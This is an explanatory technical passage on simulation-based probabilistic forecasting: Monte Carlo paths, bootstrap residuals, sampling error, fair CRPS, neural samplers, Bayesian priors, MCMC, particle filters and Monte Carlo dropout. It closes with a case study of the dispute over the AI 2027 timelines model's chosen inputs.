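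At short horizons, Zhang and colleagues compared foundation models with CSDI, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into sampled futures through many small steps and does not assume a family of distributions. CSDI's advantage over Moirai in CRPS grew as the data became less Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Moirai's mixture of predefined distributions may not be flexible enough for such data. This is plausible, but the models differ in more than their output. CSDI was trained on each dataset, while Moirai forecast series it had never seen. A cleaner test would keep the network and training data the same and change only the output head.

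The flexible models had no such advantage at long horizons. CSDI ran into memory limits, and its results were disappointing even on small datasets. TimeGrad, a diffusion model that generates one step at a time, accumulated errors as the horizon lengthened, especially in series with strong trends. Much of the difficulty was in placing the centre of the distribution. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled each input window by its own mean and standard deviation, then reversed the scaling afterwards, the step-by-step models improved on most long-horizon datasets. On one of them, a recurrent network with a flexible output overtook PatchTST, a network designed for long-range point forecasts, when both used this rescaling. A simple head on a network that follows the trend well is therefore a reasonable first choice for a long forecast of a trending series. A more flexible output is easier to justify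 at short horizons, on data such as solar power, which is exactly zero every night and can change within minutes when clouds pass.

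## Monte Carlo forecasts: simulating many future paths

The formulas of a parametric forecast give the chance that the running example exceeds 5 three steps ahead, which is 4.4%. A user may care more about the chance that it exceeds 5 at any of the three steps. That probability depends on the joint distribution of the three values, and an exact calculation requires a three-dimensional integral. Simulation estimates it without one:

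1. Draw a noise term at random and compute the next value from the latest one.
2. Feed the simulated value back into the model as if someone had observed it, draw new noise, and continue to the end of the horizon. This completes one path.
3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are $N$ paths.
4. Compute the statistic of interest, such as the share of paths in which an event happens or, from the sorted values at one step, that step's quantiles.

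Three paths of the running example, all starting from 5, might look like this:

| Noise drawn | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Any value above 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, −0.3, 1.4 | 4.60 | 3.38 | 4.10 | No |
| 1.2, −0.5, 0.3 | 5.20 | 3.66 | 3.23 | Yes |
| −0.4, 2.3, 0.9 | 3.60 | 5.18 | 5.04 | Yes |

As the number of paths grows, the share with at least one value above 5 converges to 20.7%. The chances of being above 5 at each of the three steps are 15.9%, 8.0% and 4.4%. Combining these as if the steps were independent would give 26.0%, which is too high because a path above 5 at one step is more likely to be above 5 at the next. The same paths also give the distributions of the three-step total, the highest value and the time spent above a limit.

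Simulation is most useful when the model is nonlinear. Suppose the next value, $X$, has mean 4 and variance 1, and the value after it is $0.1X^2$ plus zero-mean noise. Putting the mean of $X$ into the equation gives 1.6, but the correct mean is $0.1\times(16+1) = 1.7$, because the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models* (Wu and Politis, 2023) uses simulated paths to get both the best point forecast and prediction intervals for such models.

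Simulation removes the need for a formula but keeps every assumption of the model that generates the paths. Suppose the true coefficient in the running example is 0.9, but a forecaster uses 0.8. With a million simulated paths, the forecaster will estimate the chance of exceeding 5 at the third step as 4.4%, with a sampling error of a few hundredths of a percentage point, when the true chance is 19%. To represent uncertainty about the coefficient, the forecaster would have to draw a separate value for each path, as Bayesian methods do.

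### Gaussian noise or past errors

*Prediction intervals for NNETAR models* (Hyndman, 2017) describes software that simulates 1,000 paths from a neural network autoregression. By default, the software draws the noise in step 1 from a Gaussian distribution, but the user can choose to draw it from the model's past errors instead.

Statisticians call the second option the residual bootstrap. The software package tsbootstrap implements it for autoregressions. It fits the model, collects the residuals and subtracts their mean so that the noise adds no drift. For each path, it draws one residual per step, with replacement, and runs the fitted equation forward. The simulated shocks therefore keep any skew or heavy tails in the residuals.

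The bootstrap cannot draw a shock larger than the largest residual in the record. If the noise follows a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, 0.48% of values lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, and a record of 200 residuals has a 38% chance of containing none of them. In that case no simulated shock will be that large, however many paths the forecaster draws. Assuming Gaussian noise would also make such shocks far too rare. A forecaster who needs these extremes has to assume a shape for the tail, and the bootstrap is better suited to the middle 90% or so of the distribution.

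Residuals also tend to be smaller than real forecast errors. Wu and Politis correct for this with predictive residuals, which come from predicting each value with a model fitted without that value.

When a forecast covers several related series, drawing residuals separately for each would lose the dependence between them. Victoria's Economic Bulletin's *Bootstrapped prediction interval estimation* avoids this by arranging the residuals in a table with one row per date and one column per series, then drawing whole rows.

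Drawing residuals one at a time treats them as independent, so the simulated noise loses any pattern over time, such as large errors coming in clusters or positive errors tending to follow positive ones. A block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive residuals and joins them end to end, which preserves the dependence within each run.

In the random walk from the previous section, neighbouring steps had a correlation of 0.3, and the correct standard deviation after ten steps was 4.16. Drawing single steps gives 3.16, blocks of two give 3.61, and blocks of five give 4.02. The remaining error comes from the joins between blocks, where the correlation drops to zero. Longer blocks have fewer joins, but a short record contains few distinct long blocks, so the simulated paths begin to repeat stretches of the record. *Uncertainty Quantification*, a chapter of an online textbook, cites a recommended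 default length of 8 and advises longer blocks for stronger autocorrelation. It uses blocks of the training data to create alternative records for refitting the model.

Another option is the sieve bootstrap, which models the dependence first. It fits an autoregression with many past values, so that the residuals are close to independent, and then draws them one at a time. Bühlmann (2002), in *Bootstraps for Time Series*, argues that this often outperforms blocks when the process is linear, but that blocks work for a wider range of processes.

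### Sampling error

A simulated probability varies from run to run. Let $p$ be the exact probability of an event under the model. Each path contributes a 1 with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, and such a variable has variance $p(1-p)$. The paths are independent, so the variance of their average is $p(1-p)/N$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For the 4.4% probability and 100 paths, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.044\times0.956/100} \approx 0.021$, or 2.1 percentage points. The next table gives the standard errors of several results from the running example, using the standard large-sample formula for the quantile.

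| Quantity | Exact value | 100 paths | 1,000 paths | 10,000 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding 5 at step 3 | 4.4% | 2.1 points | 0.65 points | 0.21 points |
| Chance of exceeding 5 at any step | 20.7% | 4.1 points | 1.3 points | 0.40 points |
| Mean at step 3 | 2.56 | 0.14 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 97.5% quantile at step 3 | 5.37 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.038 |

These errors all shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so each additional decimal place takes 100 times as many paths. The forecast horizon does not appear in the formula. The shape of the distribution affects the size of the error but not how fast it shrinks as $N$ grows. LMU Munich's *How large does an ensemble need to be?* (2022) reports that the error in a weather ensemble's average shrinks at this rate even with fewer than ten members, both for temperature, which is nearly Gaussian, and for precipitation, which is highly skewed.

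Rare events require the most paths, because the error has to be small relative to a small probability. Estimating a small probability $p$ with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about $100/p$ paths, or roughly 2,200 for the 4.4% event and 100,000 for a one-in-a-thousand event. With only 100 paths, there is a 90% chance that the one-in-a-thousand event never appears.

### Getting more from the same number of paths

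Several techniques reduce the sampling error without adding paths. Antithetic sampling pairs each path with a second one in which the sign of every noise term is reversed. In the running example the two errors cancel exactly, so a single pair gives the correct mean. The variance of the estimated 4.4% probability falls by only about 5%, because whether one path reaches the upper tail is almost uncorrelated with whether its mirror image does.

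A control variate uses a related quantity whose exact value is known. For the chance of exceeding 5 at any step, a good choice is the number of steps at which a path exceeds 5. Its expected value is the sum of the three per-step probabilities, 0.283, which the Gaussian formulas provide. If the simulated paths happen to average 0.30, they contain slightly too many exceedances, and the forecaster lowers the estimate in proportion:

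$$\hat p_{\text{adj}} = \hat p - \beta\,(\bar S - 0.283).$$

Here $\bar S$ is the simulated average, and the best $\beta$, about 0.58, is the covariance between the two quantities divided by the variance of the count. The adjustment removes about 80% of the variance, so 1,000 paths with it are as accurate as 5,000 without it.

Importance sampling is designed for rare events. The chance that the next value exceeds 8, four standard deviations above its mean, is about 0.003%. Ordinary simulation would need about 3.2 million draws to estimate this chance with a relative error of 10%. If the forecaster instead draws from a Gaussian centred on 8, about half the draws exceed 8. Weighting each draw by the ratio of the original density to the new one corrects for the shift, and about 450 draws give the same accuracy. Computing the weights requires the density of the noise, which a diffusion model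 does not supply directly.

### Scoring a forecast made of draws

Sampling error also affects the CRPS. For a sample $x_1,\dots,x_M$, the usual formula is

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac1M\sum_{i}|x_i-y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|.$$

The double sum has $M^2$ terms, but $M$ of them compare a draw with itself and equal zero. Let $D$ be the expected distance between two independent draws. The second part then has expectation $\frac{M-1}{2M}D$, which is slightly less than the $\frac12 D$ it should be. If the forecast is calibrated in the sense that the outcome behaves like one more draw, the first part has expectation $D$. Together these give

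$$\mathbb E[\text{CRPS}_M] = D - \frac{M-1}{2M}D = \left(1+\frac1M\right)\frac D2,$$

where $D/2$ is the expected score with infinitely many draws. A calibrated forecast with 10 draws therefore scores 10% worse than it would with an unlimited number, and one with 100 draws scores 1% worse.

Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, derive a more general version, in which the inflation is $D/(2M)$ whether or not the forecast is calibrated. It requires only that the members be exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would make no statistical difference. Forecasters can use this result to compare two systems with different numbers of members.

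Leutbecher's *Ensemble size* (2017) measured the effect at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with 200 simulations for each of 92 days. Ensembles of 50 members scored 2% worse than the estimate for an infinite ensemble, and ensembles of 200 scored 0.5% worse, as the factor predicts. The loss was larger in the tail in a separate calculation with Gaussian draws, where the error score for the 0.98 quantile was 7% worse with 50 members and 2% worse with 200.

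The fair CRPS corrects the bias by averaging only over pairs of different draws:

$$\text{fCRPS} = \frac1M\sum_{i}|x_i-y| - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}|x_i-x_j|.$$

For the members 2, 4 and 6 and the outcome 5, the ordinary score was 0.78. The average distance between different members is $16/6 \approx 2.67$, and half of that is 1.33, so the fair score is $1.67-1.33 \approx 0.33$.

The choice matters most when a developer uses the score to train a model. If outcomes are Gaussian and a model issues $M$ Gaussian draws around the correct mean, the ordinary CRPS is best when the model's standard deviation is too small, at 0.69 of the true value for five draws, 0.82 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) also finds that the ordinary score rewards overconfidence. The fair score removes this reward,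 but only if the members behave as independent draws from one distribution. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a neural weather model, keeps the ordinary score because the model's ensemble repeatedly reuses a limited set of starting states.

The fair score also has a flaw when used for training. If two of three members equal the outcome, the third member's distance from the outcome adds the same amount to both parts of the formula. The score is then zero however far away that member is, so training does nothing to correct it. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) gives an "almost fair" score, a weighted average of the two versions, which avoids this problem but introduces a small bias.

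### Samplers learned by neural networks

DeepAR, developed at Amazon, follows the algorithm at the start of this section but replaces the equation with a recurrent network. The network keeps a summary of the series so far, outputs the parameters of a distribution for the next value, draws from it and updates the summary with the draw. If the output distribution is Gaussian, the forecast for the first step is exactly Gaussian. At later steps, each path has a different history and therefore a different mean and standard deviation, so the distribution over all paths is a mixture of many Gaussians and need not be Gaussian itself. Errors can build up because the network learns from real past values but forecasts later steps from its own draws.

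The original Chronos runs the same loop with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It rescales the series and draws each new value from the network's probabilities for several thousand bins. The bins cover a fixed range, so the simulated paths cannot follow a strongly growing series past the highest bin.

TimeGrad also moves through the horizon one step at a time, but it draws each step's values with a diffusion model. In training, the developers mix a real value $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to varying degrees,

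$$x_k = \sqrt{a_k}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_k}\,\epsilon, \qquad k=1,\dots,K,$$

where $a_k$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. A network sees $x_k$, the level $k$ and a summary of the history, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a forecast, TimeGrad begins with pure noise and removes a little of it in each of $K$ passes. Every pass involves only a Gaussian, but a long chain of them can produce almost any shape.

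A normalizing flow gets from Gaussian noise to a forecast in one pass, through an invertible function. The Box-Cox transformation is a very simple example, with a single parameter, and a flow stacks many flexible transformations whose parameters depend on the history. If $g$ converts a value $x$ back into noise $z$, the density of the forecast is

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(g(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right|.$$

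The last term accounts for how much the function stretches or compresses space around $x$. Developers can therefore train a flow directly on the logarithmic score. Because the function is continuous and invertible, it cannot split the Gaussian into fully separate pieces. A flow used to forecast the factory that either runs or stays closed would leave some probability between those two outcomes.

Sundial, a foundation model from Tsinghua University, uses a related method called flow matching. Its network learns which direction to move a point so that random noise gradually becomes a plausible future. Sundial generates many time steps at once, as a patch. A large transformer processes the history, and a much smaller network then makes the $K$ small moves for each draw.

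The samplers differ greatly in how often they have to run a network. For 100 paths of 24 steps, the counts are roughly as follows:

| Sampler | Network runs for $N$ paths of $H$ steps | 100 paths, 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | $N\times H$ | 2,400 small runs |
| Chronos (original) | $N\times H$ | 2,400 runs of a transformer |
| Flow, one time step at a time | $N\times H$ | 2,400 |
| TimeGrad with $K=100$ | $N\times H\times K$ | 240,000 |
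| Sundial with $K=50$, horizon within one patch | 1 large, $N\times K$ small | 1 large, 5,000 small |

A graphics processor can simulate many paths in parallel, but it must compute the steps within each path in order because each step depends on the earlier ones. Longer horizons therefore slow DeepAR, Chronos and TimeGrad, and adding hardware cannot remove this slowdown.

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Samples to Scenarios*, counted the arithmetic operations needed to forecast daily exchange rates. One path took about 29,000 operations with DeepAR, 5.8 million with a flow called TempFlow and 190 million with TimeGrad, and 100 paths took about 100 times as many. These figures depend on the size of each network as well as the method. TimeGrad had a much better CRPS than DeepAR on four of five datasets but a worse one on exchange rates. DeepAR also did worse than classical exponential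 smoothing on three datasets, so this comparison probably understates what DeepAR can do.

### Scenarios with explicit probabilities

Dai and colleagues propose replacing sampling with a model, TimePrism, that outputs a fixed list of scenarios and their probabilities in one pass. They object that random paths come without individual probabilities, can miss rare events and take more computation with each extra draw. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because a user can estimate the probability of any event they can define by counting the paths in which it occurs. Still, a short list of distinct futures is easier to plan with than a hundred noisy curves.

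TimePrism consists of three linear layers. It splits the recent past into a smooth trend and a remainder. One layer produces 25 possible trends, another produces 25 seasonal patterns, and adding each trend to each pattern gives 625 scenarios. The third layer assigns the probabilities. In training, the scenario closest to the actual outcome moves towards it, and the probability layer learns to predict which scenario will be closest. (The published experiments use a slightly softened version of this rule.)

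Ideally, each scenario is the average of all the futures closer to it than to any other scenario, and its probability is the chance that the future falls in that region. This can hold only approximately, because 625 scenarios built from 50 components cannot move independently. Replacing a region by its average also discards the variation inside it. For example, the best two scenarios for a standard Gaussian are −0.80 and 0.80, which have a variance of 0.64 instead of 1 and assign no probability to values above 1.

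Dai and colleagues compared TimePrism with seven other models, each represented by 100 draws. The table shows the CRPS on five datasets. The last column is from a single run in which TimePrism received a longer history, similar to what the other models use.

| Dataset | Best competitor | TimePrism, 1 scenario | TimePrism, 625 scenarios | 625 scenarios, longer history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.232 | 0.409 | 0.133 | 0.210 |
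| Exchange rates | 0.648 | 0.596 | 0.468 | 0.461 |
| Solar power | 0.236 | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.224 |
| Traffic | 0.162 | not reported | 0.111 | 0.184 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.484 | not reported | 0.506 | 0.505 |

TimePrism performed best on four of the five datasets. For exchange rates, it used about 510,000 operations, less than a fifth of what DeepAR needed for 100 paths. The finite number of draws cannot explain TimePrism's lead, since it worsens a calibrated competitor's results by only about 1%.

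Dai and colleagues attribute the result to the use of scenarios, but the second column of results suggests another cause. With one scenario, TimePrism produces an ordinary point forecast, yet on exchange rates and solar power that forecast beat every competitor's full distribution. A calibrated Gaussian normally scores 29% better than its own median, so the competitors' forecasts must have been poorly centred or poorly calibrated on these data. The electricity results are better evidence for the scenarios, because TimePrism's score was poor with one scenario and excellent with 625.

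The advantage also depends on the length of the history and the type of network. With the longer history, TimePrism matched the best competitor on solar power and was behind it on traffic. When Dai and colleagues replaced the linear layers with an untuned transformer, the scenario method had the best CRPS on only two of the five datasets.

Their second measure, Distortion, is the error of the closest path in the set. TimePrism had the lowest Distortion on all five datasets, but it had 625 scenarios while the samplers had 100 draws. A version with 16 scenarios still beat all the samplers on three datasets, so the number of paths doesn't fully explain its lead. Distortion also favours smooth paths. A realistic draw contains random noise, and over thousands of values with mostly independent noise, almost every draw lies about 1.4 times as far from the outcome as the forecast mean does. On solar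 power, TimePrism with a single scenario scored 0.27, while the best of 100 draws from each sampler scored 0.51 or higher.

Dai and colleagues checked TimePrism's calibration on only two datasets. Its probabilities were nearly right for exchange rates and slightly too cautious for solar power, so the lost variation within regions did not make these forecasts too narrow. The model also requires a fixed input length and horizon, and it did worse than exponential smoothing and a sampling model on an additional mobility dataset.

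## Bayesian simulation: how chosen priors enter a forecast

In the simulations so far, every path used the same coefficient, 0.8. A Bayesian forecaster treats the coefficient as unknown and draws a new value for each path. The distribution of those values comes from two ingredients. The prior, $p(\theta)$, is the distribution the forecaster assigns to the unknown quantity $\theta$ before using the data. The likelihood, $p(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid\theta)$, is the probability density of the observed series if $\theta$ were the true value. Bayes' rule multiplies them to give the posterior,

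$$p(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_T) \propto p(\theta)\,p(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid\theta),$$

where $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The predictive distribution averages the model's forecasts over the posterior:

$$p(y_{T+h}\mid y_1,\dots,y_T) = \int p(y_{T+h}\mid\theta,y_1,\dots,y_T)\,p(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_T)\,d\theta.$$

Suppose a forecaster knows from similar series that the coefficient in the running example is probably near 0.5, and chooses a Gaussian prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. A record of about 27 values then gives an estimate of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.115. When the prior is Gaussian and the noise is Gaussian with known variance, the posterior is Gaussian too. Its mean weights the prior and the data by their precision, which is one divided by the variance. The prior has a precision of 25 and the data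 have a precision of about 75, so

$$\text{mean} = \frac{25\times0.5+75\times0.9}{25+75} = 0.8, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{25+75}} = 0.1.$$

The forecaster draws a coefficient from this posterior, simulates a path with it, and repeats. The standard deviation three steps ahead rises from 1.43 to about 1.75. Random noise contributes 2.10 of the 3.08 variance, and uncertainty about the coefficient contributes 0.98. The chance of exceeding 5 at that step rises from 4.4% to 9.7%.

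Each path has to keep its coefficient from start to finish. If the software draws a new one at every step, high and low values partly cancel within a path and the standard deviation is only 1.54.

The posterior also gives a 2.3% probability to coefficients above 1, for which the series grows without limit. This makes little difference over three steps, but over thirty steps a coefficient of 1.1 takes the average path from 5 to 87. A forecaster who is sure that the series is stable can rule out such paths with a prior that gives no probability to coefficients of 1 or more.

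### Two priors for one trend

Priors have their largest effect on long forecasts from short records. For example, ten years of a firm's annual sales give nine yearly changes. The changes average 4 units, and each contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 6, so the estimated trend has a standard error of 2. Two forecasters use a random walk with drift. The first doubts that growth will last and chooses a prior for the yearly trend with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The second has seen similar firms grow by about 6 units a year and chooses a prior with mean 6 and the same standard deviation.

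The table shows their forecasts after nine changes, and what they would be after 100 changes with the same average.

| Changes observed | Prior mean | Posterior mean | Expected growth over 20 years | Standard deviation at 20 years | Chance that sales are below today's level in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 2.0 | 40 | 39 | 15% |
| 9 | 6 | 5.0 | 100 | 39 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.7 | 73 | 29 | 0.6% |
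| 100 | 6 | 4.2 | 83 | 29 | 0.2% |

With nine changes in the record, the forecasters' probabilities of a decline differ by a factor of about 30. The record can't show which prior is better, because an average change of 4 is only about twice as probable under the second prior as under the first. Next year's sales won't show this either, because the forecasts for that year are only 3 units apart and each has a standard deviation of 6.2.

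The data eventually outweigh both priors, because each observation adds to the precision of the data while the precision of the prior stays the same. The prior has half the weight after nine changes and 8% after 100. The remaining difference of half a unit a year still adds up to 10 units over 20 years.

In some cases, no amount of data of the same kind will remove the prior's influence. If the prior gives zero probability to a value, the posterior does too. The data may also contain no information about the quantity that matters. Suppose sales follow an S-shaped logistic curve, growing almost exponentially at first and then leveling off at a ceiling. As long as sales are below 1% of the ceiling, the curve differs from an exponential by less than 1%. With measurement errors of 5%, the record cannot show whether the ceiling is 100 or 1,000 times the current level, so the forecast for the distant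 future depends almost entirely on the prior for the ceiling.

A forecaster can find out how much the choice of prior matters by repeating the calculation with other defensible priors. If the forecast changes, the range of forecasts is more informative than any single one.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

The Gaussian example had a formula for the posterior, but most models do not, because the integral that rescales it is too hard to compute. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this integral by producing a chain of draws in which each depends on the one before. The simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, works as follows:

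1. From the current value $\theta$, propose a nearby value $\theta'$ by adding a random step.
2. Multiply prior by likelihood at both values, and compute the ratio $r$ of the result at $\theta'$ to the result at $\theta$. The unknown scaling factor cancels.
3. Move to $\theta'$ if $r$ is at least 1. Otherwise, move with probability $r$, or stay and count the current value again.

With the posterior above, the algorithm has a 61% chance of accepting a proposed move from 0.8 to 0.9 and always accepts the reverse move. In the long run, the share of the chain's steps in each region approaches that region's posterior probability.

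Successive draws are correlated, so they contain less information than independent ones. If the correlation between draws $k$ steps apart is $\rho^k$, then $N$ draws estimate the posterior mean about as accurately as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent draws. With $\rho = 0.95$, 10,000 draws are worth about 256. The standard error of the mean coefficient is then 0.006 instead of 0.001. Every proposal usually requires the likelihood of the whole series, so this inefficiency is expensive for long records and large models.

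The chain also needs time to forget its starting point. Forecasters discard the early draws and run several chains from widely separated starting values. They then compare the variance between the chains' means, $B/n$, with the average variance within the chains, $W$, where $n$ is the length of each chain:

$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{n-1}{n}W + \frac{B}{n}}{W}}.$$

An $\hat R$ near 1 is a good sign, and analysts commonly require a value below 1.01. If two chains stay around 0.7 and two around 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.03, $\hat R$ is about 4.

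This check can miss a problem if the posterior has two separate peaks. Suppose the chains cannot cross between the peaks, and each of four chains is equally likely to start near either one. There is a 1 in 8 chance that all four end up at the same peak and miss the other, yet $\hat R$ is close to 1. Convergence also doesn't show whether the prior was sensible. In the sales example, both forecasters' chains would pass every check.

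### Particle filters

A chain of this kind works on a fixed record, and the forecaster has to run it again when a new observation arrives. Particle filters instead update a set of simulated states, called particles, as the data come in. They apply to the state-space models from the section on parametric forecasts, but without the requirement that the system be linear and Gaussian. Fearnhead and Künsch (2017), in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation*, describe the simplest version, the bootstrap filter, which repeats three steps:

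1. Draw a new set of particles from the old one, with replacement and with probabilities equal to their weights.
2. Move each particle forward through the model with its own random noise.
3. Weight each particle by the likelihood of the new measurement if that particle were the true state.

Each forecast is the prior for the next measurement. Suppose four particles in the running example have moved to 3, 4, 5 and 6, and an instrument whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 reads 5. Their weights are then 0.0003, 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. In the next round the filter makes about three copies of the particle at 5, and fresh noise separates them. To forecast further ahead, the user repeats the second step without new measurements.

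The copies separate only if the model contains noise. If the particles carry an unknown constant, such as the 0.8, copies of it stay identical. Each round of copying leaves fewer distinct values, and the model creates no new ones. One remedy that Fearnhead and Künsch describe is to add a little artificial noise before moving the particles.

High dimensions cause a more serious failure, in which almost all the weight falls on a single particle. The logarithm of a particle's weight is a sum with one term for each measurement, so its variance grows with the number of measurements. Suppose the state has $d$ independent components with variance 1, and each has its own measurement with an error variance of 1. The variance of the log weight is then $2.5d$ on average. A particle whose log weight is one standard deviation above average has about 5 times the weight of a particle with the average log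 weight when $d=1$, 150 times when $d=10$, and five billion times when $d=200$.

*Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) reports simulations of a similar system, in which a 200-dimensional state required at least $10^{11}$ particles. *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (2008) proves that the largest weight approaches 1 as the dimension and the number of particles grow, unless the number of particles grows extremely fast.

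The number of particles the filter needs grows exponentially with the variance of the log likelihood, so it does not depend on the dimension of the state alone. A state with 200 components may be manageable if instruments measure only three of them. Weather forecasters, however, typically have millions of measurements, which makes this variance very large (*What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us*, 2015). The ensemble Kalman filter avoids the collapse by giving all members equal weight, but according to *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024), it provably converges to the right distribution only for linear Gaussian systems.

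### Monte Carlo dropout

A neural network can have millions of weights, which makes Markov chain Monte Carlo very slow. Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that needs much less computation. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed keeping it on during forecasting. The user runs the same network many times with different units switched off and treats the differences among the outputs as uncertainty about the weights. Gal and Ghahramani derived a correspondence between dropout training and approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a layered model that assigns a prior directly to functions.

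The developer's choice of $p$ acts as an implicit prior, because it controls how much the sampled networks differ. Suppose 100 units each contribute 0.04 to a forecast of 4. The software switches units off independently and divides the remaining contributions by $1-p$ to keep the average at 4. If unit $i$ contributes $c_i$, the standard deviation across runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

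This equals 0.13 for a dropout rate of 10% and 0.40 for a rate of 50%. The formula does not include the number of observations. More data can change the contributions, but once these stabilise, the spread stays at a fixed value above zero. In the Bayesian calculation for the running example, by contrast, the standard deviation of the coefficient keeps shrinking towards zero as the record grows.

Ian Osband and his co-authors made this objection in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They prove that duplicating every observation in the training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, so it is the same whether a network is trained on one copy of a dataset or a thousand. They call the example somewhat contrived, since real datasets do not consist of copies, but it isolates the problem that the dropout rate does not depend on the data.

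One way to make the dropout rate depend on the data is concrete dropout, a variant in which the network learns the rate during training. A penalty discourages rates near zero, but its influence weakens as the dataset grows, so the rate can fall and the forecast spread can shrink. Choosing the rate that scores best on held-out data also ties it to the data, though less directly.

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) offers a different defence, interpreting dropout as an implicit bootstrap in which each subset of the network's parameters represents a different view of the training data. This gives an intuitive reason for the outputs to vary, but it does not answer Osband's objection. A real bootstrap's estimates move closer together as the record grows, but those from dropout with a fixed rate need not. The paper acknowledges that switching off units after training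 does not reproduce the effect of training on different data.

### Networks trained on a simulated prior

A prior-data fitted network does most of the Bayesian computation during training. For each of a very large number of datasets, the developer draws parameters from a prior, simulates the data with them, hides part of the data, and trains the network to predict the hidden values under the logarithmic score. Because the logarithmic score is proper, the best possible output is the posterior predictive distribution under that prior.

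For example, a developer could draw coefficients from the Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 and simulate a first-order autoregression with each. Given the 27 values from the start of this section, a network perfectly trained on these simulations would output the three-step forecast with a standard deviation of 1.75. It would do so in a single pass, without computing a posterior for the coefficient.

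TabPFN-TS forecasts time series with TabPFN, a network trained on synthetic tables. It represents each time step as a table row, with columns for features such as the day of the week and the position in the record, and uses the network to predict the missing values in the future rows. Other networks learn directly from synthetic series made of random trends, seasonal cycles and noise. In both cases, the prior is the program that generates the training data.

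Such a program can encode knowledge that is hard to write as a formula, but users may struggle to identify its assumptions. If the simulated series never contain a sudden change of level, training gives the network no basis for predicting one. Checking sensitivity to the prior also takes a lot of compute, because each alternative requires a new training run. TabPFN-TS predicts each future row separately, so it provides only marginal distributions.

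### A dispute over chosen inputs

The effect of chosen inputs is easiest to see when the record is short and the forecast reaches far beyond it. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with one such forecast, a simulation of when AI would be able to do any coding task as well as the best engineers, but faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the simulation's two versions extrapolated time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, here 80%.

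The forecasters drew most inputs from lognormal distributions and calculated an arrival date for each set of draws. The resulting dates form a prior predictive distribution, because the simulation did not weight the draws by how well they reproduced past data.

Much depended on the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave a 45% probability to growth in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

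$$T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $T_0/\alpha$, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The next table uses the simulation's central values (a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months) and leaves out any speedup from AI helping with research. The target is ten years of work at 2,000 hours a year, because one of the forecasters used a ten-year threshold.

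| Reduction per doubling, $\alpha$ | Months to a ten-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 73 | never |
| 5% | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 20% | 22 | 22.5 |

In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the simulation fixed $\alpha$ at 10% and the starting horizon at 15 minutes. The spread of dates therefore left out uncertainty about one of the most influential inputs. $T_0/\alpha$ does not depend on the starting horizon, so the curve would reach infinity on the same date even if AI could so far manage only tasks that take a few nanoseconds.

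titotal then fitted two curves with three parameters each to the 11 available data points. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. This is the problem of the distant ceiling again, since the data say little about the part of the curve that determines the forecast.

The second version of the simulation started from the date when AI would reach a score of 1.5, the level of the best human, on a set of machine-learning research tasks. In the write-up, the forecasters fitted a logistic curve to past scores, with an assumed upper limit of 2.0, and noted that limits from 1.75 to 2.25 gave similar results. titotal objected that all of these limits are above the target, whereas a limit of 1.4 would mean that AI never reaches it. The code drew the date from ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, not from the fitted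 curve, although one of them, Eli Lifland, told titotal that the fit had informed those choices.

The forecasters replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They accepted that many curves fit the data and that their code contained a bug that alone had made the median nine months too early. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus some smaller ones by the forecasters, moved the simpler version's median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

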